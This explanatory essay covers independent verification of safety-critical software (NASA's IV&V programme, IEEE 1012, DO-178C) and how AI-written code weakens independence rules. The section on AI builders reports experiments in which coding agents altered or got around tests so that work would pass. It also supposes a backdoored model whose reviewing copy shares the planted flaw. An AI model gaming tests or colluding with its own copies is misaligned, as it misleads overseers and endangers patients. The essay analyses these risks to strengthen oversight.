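# Independent verification and separation of duties for AI-written code

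## What independence rules guard against, and what AI authorship changes

Independent verification is the practice of having someone other than a product's maker check that the product works. Many software firms do it voluntarily. Where a software fault can kill people, as in aircraft, spacecraft, medical devices and chemical plants, regulators and standards bodies require it and specify who may check whom. The US space agency, NASA, runs a programme, separate from its mission projects, that examines mission software. DO-178C, the standard aviation authorities use to judge airborne software, lists checks that someone other than the developer must carry out. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic systems that keep machinery and industrial plants safe, specifies how independent a project's safety assessor must be. The US military applies a similar principle to nuclear weapons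 by forbidding anyone to be alone with one.

Independence rules were written when it was safe to assume that a human had written the code. They called for a second person for several reasons, and there was little need to say which mattered most because a second engineer usually served all of them at once. When an AI system writes the code, the tests and the proofs, a check can serve one of those purposes without serving the others.

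### One small function

An infusion pump pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a controlled rate. Suppose that its software contains a function to prevent overdoses. Each time the pump is about to deliver a dose, the function receives the amount that the nurse requested and returns the amount that the pump may deliver. (The drug and the numbers are inventions.)

The *specification* is the written statement, in prose or in logic, of what a program must do. Here it is a single sentence saying that the pump must not deliver more than 10 mg in any hour. *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), a guidance document from the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, distinguishes specifications from requirements. A requirement can be any need or expectation, stated or implied, and a specification is a document that states requirements. The need behind the 10 mg limit is that the drug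 should not harm the patient.

The *implementation* is the code itself. If r is the requested dose and D is the amount the patient has received in the past 60 minutes, a correct implementation returns the smaller of r and 10 − D. For example, if a patient has had 7 mg in the past hour and the nurse requests 5 mg more, the patient will get 3 mg.

A *test* runs the function on one chosen input and compares the output with an expected result. The source of that expected result is the *test oracle*. In the case just described, the oracle is a person who read the specification and did the subtraction. Strictly, a passing test is evidence only about its own input.

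A *proof* covers every input. For this function it takes three steps. Before the first dose, the hour's total is 0. A dose adds at most 10 − D to a total of D, so the total afterwards is at most 10. Between doses the total can only fall, as old doses drop out of the 60-minute window. So it never exceeds 10. Proofs about real programs run to thousands of steps, so engineers check them with a proof checker, a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. The result holds no matter who wrote the code, which is why Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, could let AI agents write security software under a prover's control.

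*Verification* means showing that a program meets its specification. *Validation* means showing that the specification, and the program built to it, do what people need. NASA's *IV&V Overview* (independent verification and validation) summarizes the difference in two questions: "Are we building the product right?" and "Are we building the right product?" The dose function passes verification, since the proof above is sound. It may well fail validation, because the specification ignores weight, and ten milligrams an hour could be safe for an 80 kg adult but dangerous for a 15 kg child. Tests and proofs against that one-sentence specification can't reveal this problem, so someone has to ask a clinician.

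The FDA concedes that a developer cannot test forever and that it is hard to know how much evidence is enough. A manufacturer ends up with a level of confidence, so somebody must decide when to stop testing. If the builder (the person or AI system that produces the code) decides, that decision can go wrong for four different reasons.

### Four dangers

One risk is that the code and its checks share a misreading of the specification. Suppose a pump may deliver at most 10 mg "in any hour", meaning any stretch of 60 minutes. A builder might take this to mean each hour on the clock and write a counter that resets at nine, ten and eleven. The pump could then deliver 10 mg at 9:55 and another 10 mg at 10:05. If the same builder writes the tests, one of them might request exactly those two doses and expect the pump to deliver both. A proof would also succeed if the builder wrote the formal specification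 as "the total since the last reset never exceeds 10". Every check would pass, and the patient would receive twice the hourly limit in ten minutes.

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) describes code and tests based on the same wrong idea as "mutually consistent and jointly wrong". The paper is about coding agents, AI systems that write, run and repair code with little human help, but the problem is as old as programming. More effort by the builder does not help, because every new test comes from the same wrong idea. The rules that address this problem require someone else to work out the expected results from the requirements, without looking at the code.

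A builder can also have a blind spot despite understanding the specification. Suppose the builder's function correctly keeps its record of past doses in permanent storage, so that it survives a battery change, but the builder never thinks to test a battery change. A year later, a colleague moves the record to working memory to make the pump respond faster. All the tests still pass, but after the next battery change the pump treats a patient who has just had 10 mg as having had none.

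Changes of this kind have led to recalls of medical devices. The FDA examined 3,140 device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 of them to software. In 192 of those, the manufacturer introduced the defect in a change made after the product first went on sale. The figures are old and don't show how many of the defects got past a test suite with a gap in it, but they do show that a gap in the tests for post-release changes would matter.

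Sion and April found this blind spot in an AI builder. They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 write three small Python services from written specifications, five times each. All 15 programs passed the hidden tests. The builder's own tests caught an average of 85% of 46 faults planted in working versions of the services. Tests by a second instance of the same model, which had not seen the builder's conversation, caught 95%. Two of the planted faults tied a record to a user's login session instead of to the user. The builder had handled both points correctly in every program it wrote, but its tests missed these faults in all ten attempts, while the second instance's tests caught them in six of the ten.

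The study was small, the faults were artificial, and the whole advantage came from two of the three services. Because the builder never produced a faulty program, the experiment could not show a shared misreading even if the model is prone to them. Still, the blind spot appeared even with a strong model and careful specifications. Rules against blind spots let someone else choose what to examine. NASA's verifiers, for instance, choose for themselves which parts of the software to analyse and which methods to use.

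Independence rules also guard against conflicts of interest. Suppose the pump is due to ship on Friday, and on Wednesday a test fails because rounding lets through 10.3 mg. The builder changes the expected result from "at most 10" to "at most 10.5", and the test passes. The change may be harmless, as many tolerances are, but the person who judged it harmless had a lot to lose by deciding otherwise. Managerial and financial independence address this problem by putting the verifier under a different manager and on a different budget. So do the separation that IEC 61508 requires between assessor and project, and the limits on how far a regulator may let a manufacturer's own staff approve its products. Personal sign-off, in which a named individual formally accepts responsibility for a release, gives the signer something to lose if the product fails.

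The remaining danger is deliberate wrongdoing. A builder who wants to hurt someone could have the function ignore the limit whenever the nurse enters one particular patient number. Ordinary tests, even those an honest outsider derives from the specification, will almost certainly miss this because they are unlikely to include that number by chance. The builder may also know the tests and design around them. Two-person integrity and separation of duties guard against this by preventing anyone from completing a harmful act alone, so whoever writes a change cannot also approve and install it.

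An independence rule can protect against one of these dangers and do nothing about another. An outside firm with its own budget has no motive to pass bad work, but if it only reruns the builder's tests, it will confirm the builder's misreading. A colleague at the next desk may read "any hour" correctly but be under just as much pressure to ship on Friday. Tool qualification (the evidence regulators want before anyone relies on a tool's output without checking it) exists because checking programs also miss some kinds of error.

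### When the builder is an AI system

The best-known figures on how much code AI systems write come from AI companies reporting on themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's own codebase as of May. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reported, from the company's filing for a stock-market listing, that the share had passed 90% by September. Both figures come from Anthropic, which sells a coding agent. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) adds that the filing does not define "contribution", which could mean a line, an edit or a batch of edits, and that Anthropic acknowledges that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics.

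Google put the AI-generated share of its new code at 75% in April 2026, subject to engineers' approval, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), which also notes that nobody has measured the share across the industry. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'* reported in October that Pichai no longer considers the percentage meaningful because, he says, AI now influences nearly every line the company ships. These figures don't cover the software in aircraft or infusion pumps, but they show that large engineering organisations already routinely use AI to write code at scale. Pump makers hire from the same pool of engineers and buy the same tools.

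The most obvious change is volume. A rule that a second person must read every line made sense when people typed all the code themselves. According to Anthropic's filing, the code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 average. Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, as Anthropic warned in June, when its multiple was 8. But even if only a tenth of the increase is real, each engineer would have more than four times as much code to answer for as in 2024, and people do not read four times faster. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found across 718 firms that code review became the bottleneck once AI agents arrived.

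One model can also fill every role. A coding agent asked for the dose function will interpret "any hour", write the code, choose the tests, supply the expected results, repair whatever fails and report that the work is ready. A human engineer could do all that too, and in small firms many do, but AI makes it easier to appear to separate the roles. Opening a second session with the same model takes seconds, and that session is, in a sense, "someone other than the developer". In a 2026 survey of 377 engineers and team leads by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, 47% said that their companies have AI agents check code that the same systems wrote, according to Inc. Russia, though 82% said that staff still check most or all AI-written code by hand.

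Copies of a model share their training. A second session starts without the first one's reasoning, and Sion and April's result suggests that this alone removes part of the blind spot. A fresh session helps less with a misreading. If something in the training data inclines the model to read "any hour" as an hour on the clock, every copy will share that inclination. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when two supposedly separate components fail on the same input. Human teams also have correlated faults, but two engineers at least differ in their schooling and past mistakes. Shared training matters even more for deliberate wrongdoing. If someone had tampered with a model's training so that it plants a flaw under certain conditions, a copy assigned to review the code could carry the same instruction, and a single party could then in effect satisfy a rule that requires two to agree.

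The evidence suggests that using an AI builder does not remove the problem of motive, even though a model has no bonus or deadline. Sion and April argue that when an agent's work ends once the tests pass, the tests act as a reward, and that far more programs will pass a handful of tests than will meet the specification. They cite experiments in which coding agents altered or got around tests that conflicted with the specification. An agent, like a person, may therefore loosen a limit from "at most 10" to "at most 10.5".

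AI authorship also removes the employee who wrote the code and could explain it. The FDA still holds device manufacturers responsible for the adequacy of the software in their devices, even when they bought it from somebody else, and that principle does not depend on who or what wrote it. But when a person wrote the pump's counter, an investigator could ask that person why it resets on the hour, and the person's job and reputation were at stake in the answer. When a coding agent wrote it, the engineer who approved the change may never have thought about the counter.

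### What to ask of each rule

The wording of an old independence rule seldom settles whether it carries over to AI-written code. That depends on why the rule worked. It may have worked because the builder and the verifier were different people, because they belonged to different organisations, because they made different mistakes, or because someone could be held to account.

A common rule requires a second engineer to approve every change, and AI authorship affects it differently depending on its purpose. If the rule is meant to ensure that two people would have to conspire to do harm, two sessions of one model do not satisfy it. If it is meant to bring fresh attention, a second session helps somewhat, but experiments are needed to establish how much. If it is meant to ensure that the second engineer reports to another manager or works for another firm, using an AI to write the code leaves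 that separation formally intact. However, the developer and the outside verifier may both use the same model, in which case they share a source of error despite being separate organisations with separate budgets. If the rule works because the second engineer's name goes on the record, it requires a person who understood the change well enough to answer questions about it.

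## NASA's independent verification programme and the three kinds of independence

When a pump maker and its outside verifier both use the same AI model, judging the value of their separation requires a more precise definition of independence than "someone else". IEEE, the professional body for electrical and electronics engineers, gives one in an explanatory annex to IEEE 1012, its standard on software verification and validation (IEEE, 2005). NASA's software assurance standard defines its own independent verification and validation (IV&V) in nearly the same words.

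### Three separations

For *technical independence*, the verifiers must have had no part in developing the software, and they should form their own understanding of the problem and of how the software solves it. For the infusion pump, a technically independent verifier would read "no more than 10 mg in any hour" and decide what the pump should do at 9:55 and at 10:05 before opening the builder's code. Verifiers should also have their own tools. IEEE lets them share a compiler or a simulator with the developer when a second one would cost too much, but they must then test the shared tool to check that its errors don't hide errors in the software. Off-the-shelf tools with a long history of use don't need that testing.

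*Managerial independence* requires the verifiers to belong to a different organisation from the developers and the project's managers. The verifiers choose which parts of the software to analyse, which techniques to use, when to do the work and which problems to pursue. They report their findings to the developers and the project's managers at the same time, without needing the developers' approval first.

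*Financial independence* means that someone outside the development organisation controls the verifiers' budget. Otherwise a project running late can take the verifiers' money to finish the code. According to the standard reproduced in NASA's *IV&V Surveillance*, the verifiers don't need to control the budget themselves, as long as they have the money to finish their work and nobody uses it to put pressure on them.

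Technical independence guards against shared misreadings and blind spots. Managerial independence helps with conflicts of interest and also with blind spots, because developers who set the scope of verification will tend to leave out whatever they never thought about.

### What the weaker forms give up

Besides costing money, full separation can slow communication. The US Air Force told the committee behind the National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) that the further verifiers are removed from daily development, the longer their findings take to reach the people who could act on them. IEEE accordingly describes five common arrangements.

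The *classical* form has all three kinds of independence. The US Navy used it for Trident submarines, with one naval laboratory writing the software and another verifying it. Regulators generally require this form where a failure could kill people or cause the loss of the whole mission.

In the *modified* form, one company, the prime integrator, manages the whole development and also hires the verifiers. This compromises managerial independence, because the verifiers report to a company that does some of the development itself. IEEE considers the financial separation intact as long as the verifiers have their own budget. The National Research Council pointed out, however, that the verifiers' funding and direction come from the same part of the integrator as the developers'.

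*Integrated* verifiers have their own management and budget but work alongside the developers, review unfinished work and sit in on the developers' inspections. They give up some technical independence in return for quick feedback.

An *internal* team belongs to the company that writes the software, but preferably not to the group that wrote it. This weakens all three kinds of independence, because the team may share the assumptions that hid an error from the developers, it faces peer pressure, and the developers can take money from its budget. An *embedded* team is even closer to the developers. It checks that they follow their own procedures and is not asked to run independent tests. The National Research Council wrote that any independence such a team has comes from its own "diligence and integrity".

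IEEE rates the five forms like this:

| Form | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Internal | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

If an engineer asks a second session of a coding agent to review the pump's dose function, that session is at best an embedded verifier on this scale.

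### From Challenger to Fairmont

NASA's programme grew out of a long argument about whether the Space Shuttle needed more than the internal form of independent verification. After the Challenger accident of January 1986, NASA stopped flying Shuttles for more than two years, and a presidential commission called for more independent oversight. In January 1988 a National Research Council committee reported that NASA managed its Shuttle software work well but that the checking was not clearly independent. One IBM group wrote the primary flight software, and another verified it under the same contract. GAO (1991), the audit office of the US Congress, found that the heads of both groups answered to the same IBM manager.

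NASA thought its procedures were adequate, but under pressure from a House committee it extended a contract with Intermetrics, a company with no part in writing the Shuttle's software, to verify that software for about $4 million a year. By the time of GAO's report, NASA had implemented six of Intermetrics' 219 recommendations, deferred 29 as minor, and ruled that 133 were invalid or needed no change to the software. The other 51 were awaiting analysis or review. Shuttle managers planned to end the work in 1991, which GAO called a step backwards. The managers argued that the problems Intermetrics found were insignificant, or that NASA's own checks would have caught them, and that no Shuttle flight had ever had significant software trouble.

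NASA then asked the National Research Council for another study. By that time the work cost $3.2 million a year, out of roughly $100 million for developing and assuring the software. The council concluded that the Shuttle's software process was not adequate without IV&V, and NASA made it permanent.

In its 1993 report, the committee called independence the "most misunderstood" characteristic of IV&V. Although Intermetrics and a second Shuttle contractor, Smith Advanced Technology, were outside companies with their own staff, the committee found that they had good technical independence but little managerial or financial independence. The Shuttle Program Office provided their whole budget and direction, and a control board inside the programme decided which functions they could investigate. Intermetrics concentrated on ascent and descent, and examined other areas only when the programme raised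 a pressing issue.

In May 1992, while the committee was at work, the crew of Endeavour tried to reach a stranded Intelsat satellite on the shuttle's maiden flight. The routine that calculated the engine firings for the rendezvous failed to produce an answer, because the software stored the Shuttle's position and velocity in double precision but the limits on the calculation only in single precision. NASA nearly abandoned the rescue before it found that it could relay a suitable value from the ground. The committee traced the problem to erroneous requirements and took it as a reason to let verifiers examine functions that nobody had classed as critical. There is no evidence that Intermetrics would have caught the mismatch, but it was not free to decide to examine the routine.

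Congress funded the programme's permanent home through the fiscal year 1992 budget law, which required NASA to give West Virginia University $10 million for an IV&V facility. The building, in Fairmont, was finished in May 1994. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Program* (2014), NASA put the programme under its Office of Safety and Mission Assurance, outside the projects whose software it examines. In May 2014 the programme had 273 staff, 224 of them contractors.

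### How the programme works now

*SWE-141*, part of NASA's software engineering rules, requires independent verification and validation (IV&V) for all human spaceflight projects and for any project that costs more than $1 billion over its lifetime or carries significant radioactive material. It also covers projects that cost between $250 million and $1 billion, and cheaper high-priority ones, if their payload is in one of the two classes where NASA tolerates the least risk. The head of a mission directorate (a division that runs a family of missions) can add others.

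The Fairmont facility does the work unless NASA approves another provider, and the money normally comes from outside the project. If NASA's IV&V budget runs short, a qualifying project must pay for the service itself or seek a waiver. A project that pays for its own verifier loses some of the financial independence the rule is meant to secure. Under NASA's *SWE-223*, an advisory board reviews each proposal to relax the requirement, and the Chief of Safety and Mission Assurance, not the project manager, makes the final decision.

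Analysts should start no later than the review of the system's requirements, because late corrections cost more. They can't examine everything, since a development team can outnumber them by orders of magnitude. So they first rank the system's behaviours by how much harm a fault could do and how likely one is, then write a plan for what to analyse and how rigorously. Under NASA's *IVV 09-1* (2023), the programme's technical framework, they then examine the project's documents on the concept, requirements, tests, design, code and operation. At each stage they ask whether the software will do what it should, whether it will avoid doing what it shouldn't, and how it will respond when something goes wrong.

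The questions become more specific as the project advances. Analysts compare system requirements with the mission's objectives, check that each part of the detailed design traces back to a requirement, and look for errors and security weaknesses in the source code. They track every issue they raise until it is closed. Issues in the two most severe grades get an extra internal review before they go to the project. The analysts send reports to the project's managers, engineers and software assurance staff, and at major reviews they recommend whether the project should proceed.

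NASA bars anyone who took part in the development, and any company associated with the developer, from doing independent verification. The analysts give evidence and recommendations, and the project's managers decide whether to act on them. Intermetrics worked the same way in 1990, when the director of its avionics division said that the company's job was to identify problems and NASA's was to dispose of them.

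Some of the rules allow less independence than the definitions suggest. Verifiers choose what to analyse, but the standard tells them to negotiate their plan with the project and lets the project audit their practices. Some contracts allow the company that builds the software to hire the verifier, which then works for the builder rather than NASA. NASA can respond with what it calls a surveillance team, which confirms that the analysis happens and that the right people see the findings. The team normally does no technical analysis.

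### The record

The programme's best-documented weakness is that it did not cover all the software it should have. GAO's *Space Station* (June 1992) reported that NASA was about to start writing critical flight software for the station without any IV&V of it. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Independent Verification and Validation of Software* (2003) found that the agency had never given Fairmont a complete list of its software projects, and that staff there had been contacting NASA centres and searching the agency's websites to find them. They had not assessed one project, a $72 million laboratory for the space station, and its managers concluded that it needed IV&V only after the auditors raised the matter.

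In fiscal year 2014 NASA identified 17 projects that should have IV&V but had money for only 13. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General, the four that went without were three Earth-observing missions and a communications relay satellite. NASA spent $37.5 million on the programme in 2013, but a third of that went on the facility and running costs, and the auditors estimated that cheaper accommodation could free up to $9.7 million over four years. Under the budget plans at the time, spending on the analysis itself would fall from $25.5 million in 2014 to $18 million in 2018. A separate budget prevents projects from taking the verifiers' money, but the programme can still be underfunded when the whole agency is short of money.

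Those audits examined spending and coverage, not defects, and there is much less evidence on what the analysts find. The most concrete figure is still that six of Intermetrics' 219 recommendations led to changes. By then NASA had spent something like $10 million on the work, at $4 million a year. That was a good use of money if one of the changes prevented the loss of a crew, but not if none of them mattered. The low rate might mean that Intermetrics found little, or that the programme dismissed what it found. Intermetrics agreed with every decision NASA made on its recommendations, which suggests it found little, but this is weak evidence because the office making those decisions also paid Intermetrics.

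Other support comes from people's judgement. The Air Force told the National Research Council that its verifiers had found errors that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, and that developers took more care when a capable team was watching. An older edition of NASA's *SWE-141* cites a lesson from four spaceflight projects at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, whose staff perceived concrete benefits from independent verification beyond those of their own checks. The 1993 committee's verdict is the most persuasive of the three, because the committee reviewed the Shuttle's processes at length and firmly supported independent verification against the wishes of the programme office, but it is still expert opinion rather than measurement.

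NASA also says that new analysts with new tools kept finding issues in the Shuttle and the International Space Station well into operations, after its best engineers had worked on both. Some of these issues could have affected crew safety. NASA does not say how many there were, but even a large number would show only that another look with different tools finds more defects, and an internal team might have found them too. Separating the effect of independence from the effect of extra effort would require giving two teams the same hours and tools and having only one of them report to the developer.

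Comparing missions with and without IV&V would not show whether IV&V works either, because NASA deliberately assigns the analysts to its riskiest projects. Verified missions could fail more often simply because they were riskier to begin with. In its handbook, NASA lists disasters that it says rigorous IV&V could have prevented, including the Mars Climate Orbiter, lost in 1999 to a unit conversion error, and the first Ariane 5, a European rocket. Such claims are easier to make once the error is known.

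### Two organisations, one model

Suppose the pump maker's coding agent runs on a commercial model, and the outside firm verifying the pump licenses the same one. Verifiers were already far outnumbered when people wrote all the code, and if AI multiplies the builder's output while the firm's staff stays the same size, its analysts will want an AI system too. If one model is the best available for reading code, both companies will probably choose it.

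With a separate budget, the pump maker still can't cut the verification firm's funding when the launch is late, and the firm can afford to keep looking after it finds one problem. But if the firm spends the whole budget on more sessions of the builder's model, those sessions may repeat the builder's misreading of "any hour". The budget helps against that error only if some of it pays for a different kind of check, such as a clinician's review or a tester who works out the expected doses by hand. Both companies also now depend on one supplier, so if the supplier withdraws or changes the model, both are affected at once.

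The separate chain of command also keeps much of its value. When a test fails because the pump has delivered 10.3 mg, the firm's staff have no Friday deadline, and they report the failure directly to the pump maker's management. Separate organisations make it more likely that the verifier's sessions start without the builder's conversation, and starting that way seems to have helped the second instance in Sion and April's experiment.

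Managerial independence can fail unnoticed when verifiers choose what to examine. In 1992 a board inside the Shuttle programme limited what the verifiers could look at. An AI model could narrow the search in a similar way if the builder used it to plan the tests and the verifying firm asks the same model to rank the pump's functions by risk. Both lists might then put a battery change near the bottom, and the firm would leave the same gap as the builder even though nobody had interfered with its choice.

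Technical independence is weakened most, though how much is unclear from the wording of IEEE 1012. If a model counts as personnel, a model that wrote the code took part in the development and should not verify it. If it counts as a tool, the rule on shared tools applies, and the firm must show that the model's errors don't hide errors in the pump's software. Off-the-shelf tools with a long history of use are exempt from this test, but the exemption is a poor fit for even a popular commercial model, since a model version may be only months old. The exemption also makes sense for a compiler because thousands of users run into the same faults and report them, whereas a misread sentence in the pump's specification will come to light only in the pump.

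Suppose, as an invented example, that the builder's model and an unconnected verifier each misread one requirement in 50. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will misread the same requirement about once in 2,500. If the verifier instead uses the builder's model and repeats half of its misreadings, both will be wrong about one requirement in 100, which is 25 times as often. In each of those cases, the verifying firm may report that it found nothing wrong. These rates don't depend on the companies' budgets or reporting lines.

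So the figure that matters is how often the verifier repeats the builder's mistakes. A qualification test in the spirit of IEEE's rule would collect requirements that the builder's model has misread, give them to the verifier's model without the code, and count the repeated mistakes. Planting faults in correct programs, as Sion and April did, instead measures whether a reviewer thinks to look in a given place. The qualification test would need repeating whenever either company changed its model.

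In 1993, a National Research Council committee noted a perception that contractors could keep vital information from their overseers by calling it proprietary. Sharing a model supplier raises a similar problem. A model's training data is usually proprietary, so the verifying firm may be unable to find out whether it agrees with the builder because of the specification or because of something both model sessions learned in training. NASA's rule against companies associated with the developer doesn't obviously help. A common supplier is not normally an association of that kind; otherwise, two companies that bought the same compiler would break the rule.

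On IEEE's scale, the outside firm with the builder's model has rigorous managerial and financial independence and, at best, conditional technical independence. The integrated form has the same rating, but it gives up technical independence for quicker feedback, while the firm does so for cheaper analysis. How far the rating falls depends on what the analysts ask the model to do. Technical independence is meant to protect the step of interpreting the requirement, which the analysts still do themselves if they write down the expected doses and use the model to search the code for violations, but not if they ask the model what "any hour" means. NASA's verification plans already record the methods analysts will use on each project, so they would be a natural place to name the model and say which of these jobs it does.

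## Independence task by task in airborne software under DO-178C

NASA's analysts work for a separate organisation and choose what to examine. DO-178C, the standard for airliner software, requires a narrower form of independence across more of the work. The verifier may sit beside the developer and report to the same manager, but the standard lists specific checks that nobody may carry out on their own work.

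### Levels, objectives and evidence

RTCA, a US standards body, published the first edition of DO-178 in 1982 and wrote the current one, DO-178C (2011), with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. The US and European aviation regulators, the FAA and EASA, accept DO-178C as one way to show that software meets their safety regulations. According to EASA and FAA's *SW&AEH Task Force “Abstraction Layer” Report #3* (2024), the documents accepting it are non-binding and describe "a means, but not the only means" of complying. A manufacturer can use another method if it persuades the regulator to accept it. The task force wrote 20 criteria for judging alternative standards and chose ISO 26262, which carmakers use, for a trial.

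The *software level* determines how much evidence a project has to produce. Safety assessors set it, in a process separate from DO-178C, by asking what could happen to the aircraft if the software misbehaved. Level A means the result could be catastrophic, B hazardous, C major and D minor, while Level E software has no effect on safety. If the assessors wrongly assign Level D to software whose failure could be catastrophic, the project can comply with the standard while doing far too little checking.

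An *objective* is something the project must show, for example that the source code complies with its requirements. An *activity* is a way of showing it. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, a NASA Langley Research Center study for the FAA, point out that the activities in DO-178C are only suggestions, because a manufacturer may adopt others with the regulator's approval. The evidence that an objective has been met consists of documents such as plans, test cases and records of reviews and test results.

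### What counts as independent

DO-178C's glossary defines independence as a separation of responsibilities that ensures objective evaluation. For verification, a person other than the item's developer must do the checking, or a tool may do the equivalent of the human's check. For quality assurance, independence also includes the authority to ensure corrective action. The wording goes back at least to the 1992 edition, since independence is not among the glossary terms that the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) lists as changed in the current 2011 edition.

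The definition applies to one item at a time, so two engineers can each write half the software and check the other's half. *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*, a white paper from LDRA, which sells testing tools, summarises a discussion paper on independence in DO-248C, the standard's companion volume. According to that summary, the verifier need not work for another company or have a different reporting line. The purpose is to prevent a single misinterpretation from affecting both the design and its verification.

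In IEEE's terms, DO-178C requires a limited kind of technical independence and almost no managerial or financial independence. The author and the verifier may share a deadline and a bonus, so the standard does little about conflicts of interest, apart from the authority it gives quality-assurance staff. However, at Level A somebody other than the author must compare all the source code with its requirements, whereas NASA's analysts can examine only part of a mission's software.

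### Counting the objectives

Rapita Systems, another testing-tool vendor, publishes a common type of summary table showing how many objectives apply at each level and how many need independence. Annex A of DO-178C, which lists the objectives, has the same totals but requires independence for three fewer at each level from A to D.

| Level | Worst effect of a fault | Objectives | With independence, Rapita | With independence, Annex A |
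|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 | 30 (25 verification, 5 quality assurance) |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 | 18 (13 verification, 5 quality assurance) |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 | 5 (all quality assurance) |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 | 2 (both quality assurance) |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rapita doesn't show its working, but its figures probably include the three objectives in the last table of Annex A, which cover dealing with the certification authority and apply at every level from D to A. Adding them to the independent objectives gives exactly Rapita's figures. LDRA's list of the tables that contain independent objectives leaves that table out.

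Changes to the quality-assurance objectives can also make the editions harder to compare. Pothon (2012), in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*, explains that the 1992 edition listed some of these objectives under planning, while the 2011 edition put them all in one table. The 2011 edition also split an objective about following plans and standards into two, because Level D projects have to show only that they followed their plans.

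At Level C, where a fault can have major effects, no verification objective requires independence, so the engineer who wrote the code may also check that it complies with its requirements. Quality-assurance staff must be independent, but they check whether the project followed its own procedures, and code can be wrong even when everyone followed them.

### One Level A function

Thrust reversers redirect a jet engine's thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing. Deploying them in flight can cause a crash, so suppose that the safety assessors assign Level A to the software that permits deployment. The software team receives a *system requirement* that the reversers must not deploy in flight. (The function and the engineers are inventions.)

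Ben turns this into a *high-level requirement*, which specifies what the software must do: "Permit deployment once both main wheels have been on the ground for 0.2 seconds." He means that permission ends when the wheels leave the ground. The delay isn't in the system requirement, so the team must report it to the safety assessors. Someone other than Ben must show that his sentence complies with the system requirement and is accurate and consistent. Ana reviews the sentence and approves it. She takes "once" to mean "from then on" and doesn't think of a pilot who touches down, abandons the landing and climbs away.

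Ana then writes the *low-level requirements*, which are detailed enough to code from. Under these, the software reads both wheel switches 50 times a second and sets a permission flag when both have shown "ground" on ten readings in a row. The flag then stays set until the engines shut down. Someone other than Ana must show that these requirements comply with Ben's sentence. Ben may do it because he didn't write them. He knows what he meant by "once", so he is well placed to notice that the flag stays set even if the aircraft takes off again. If Ana could check her own work, she would probably approve it, and after an abandoned landing the software would no longer block a mistaken command to deploy.

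Suppose Ben misses the problem too. Ana writes the source code, and another engineer, Chloe, compares it with the low-level requirements. The code matches them, so Chloe correctly reports that it complies. Most of the standard's checks compare an item with the one directly above it, so an independent check at one step won't necessarily catch an error from the step before.

The compiler then produces the *object code*, the instructions that the aircraft's computer runs. Ana may not write the tests that compare it with the low-level requirements, because she wrote the source code. Those tests would pass whoever wrote them, since the low-level requirements contain her mistake. Tests based on Ben's sentence could expose the mistake, but LDRA notes that the same engineer may write those tests and the code. If Ana writes them, she may set permission to continue after take-off as the expected result.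 At Level A, though, someone else must confirm that the test procedures and results are correct.

Level A also requires modified condition/decision coverage, a measure of how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. The code sets the flag only if the left and right wheels have each shown "ground" ten times. One test with both conditions true runs every statement in that part of the code, and a second test with one condition false produces the other outcome of the decision. Modified condition/decision coverage needs a third test to show that each wheel can change the outcome on its own. The three tests are both wheels down, only the left down and only the right down. They give full coverage but still miss Ana's mistake, because the code that should clear the flag doesn't exist, and coverage can only reveal code that the tests failed to run.

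At Level A, the rules for this function come to the following:

| Item | What its author may not be the one to show | What its author may show |
|---|---|---|
| High-level requirements | They comply with the system requirements, are accurate and consistent, and contain accurate algorithms | They can be traced and verified, follow the project's standards and suit the computer |
| Low-level requirements and software architecture | They comply with the high-level requirements, are accurate and consistent, and keep separate parts of the software from interfering | They can be traced and verified, follow the project's standards and suit the computer |
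| Source code | It complies with the low-level requirements and the architecture, and is accurate and consistent | It can be traced and verified, and follows the coding standards |
| Object code | It complies with the low-level requirements and copes with abnormal inputs; the tests are correct and thorough; anything the compiler added is correct | It complies with the high-level requirements and works on the aircraft's computer |

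Two people are enough for all of this unless the project keeps the 0.2-second figure in a separate data file that it can change without verifying the object code again. In that case, according to LDRA, one person creates the file, a second verifies it, and a third, independent reviewer confirms that the verification was done properly.

None of these people has to question the system requirement. If it had prohibited deployment only above 50 feet, software that permitted deployment at 30 feet could pass every check. Holloway and Graydon describe this reliance on the system requirements as foundational and note that, if the requirements are bad, following DO-178C may simply produce a correct implementation of them.

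### What independence adds to confidence

Holloway and Graydon set out to write down the argument that DO-178C leaves implicit. They expressed it as an *assurance case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has some property such as safety. Each conclusion in an assurance case rests on premises and on a reason why those premises are sufficient. Holloway and Graydon used the standard's own words wherever they could, and they did not invent a reason where neither DO-178C nor DO-248C offered one.

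They separated the main argument from the confidence argument. The main argument is that the high-level requirements correctly refine the system requirements and that the object code satisfies the high-level requirements. If the system requirements cover everything needed for safety, software that meets them is safe enough. The confidence argument gives reasons to trust the evidence for these claims. Independence belongs almost entirely to the confidence argument. The claim that Ana's code complies with its low-level requirements is the same at Levels C and B, but at Level B somebody else has to show it. Every difference between Levels B and A concerns confidence.

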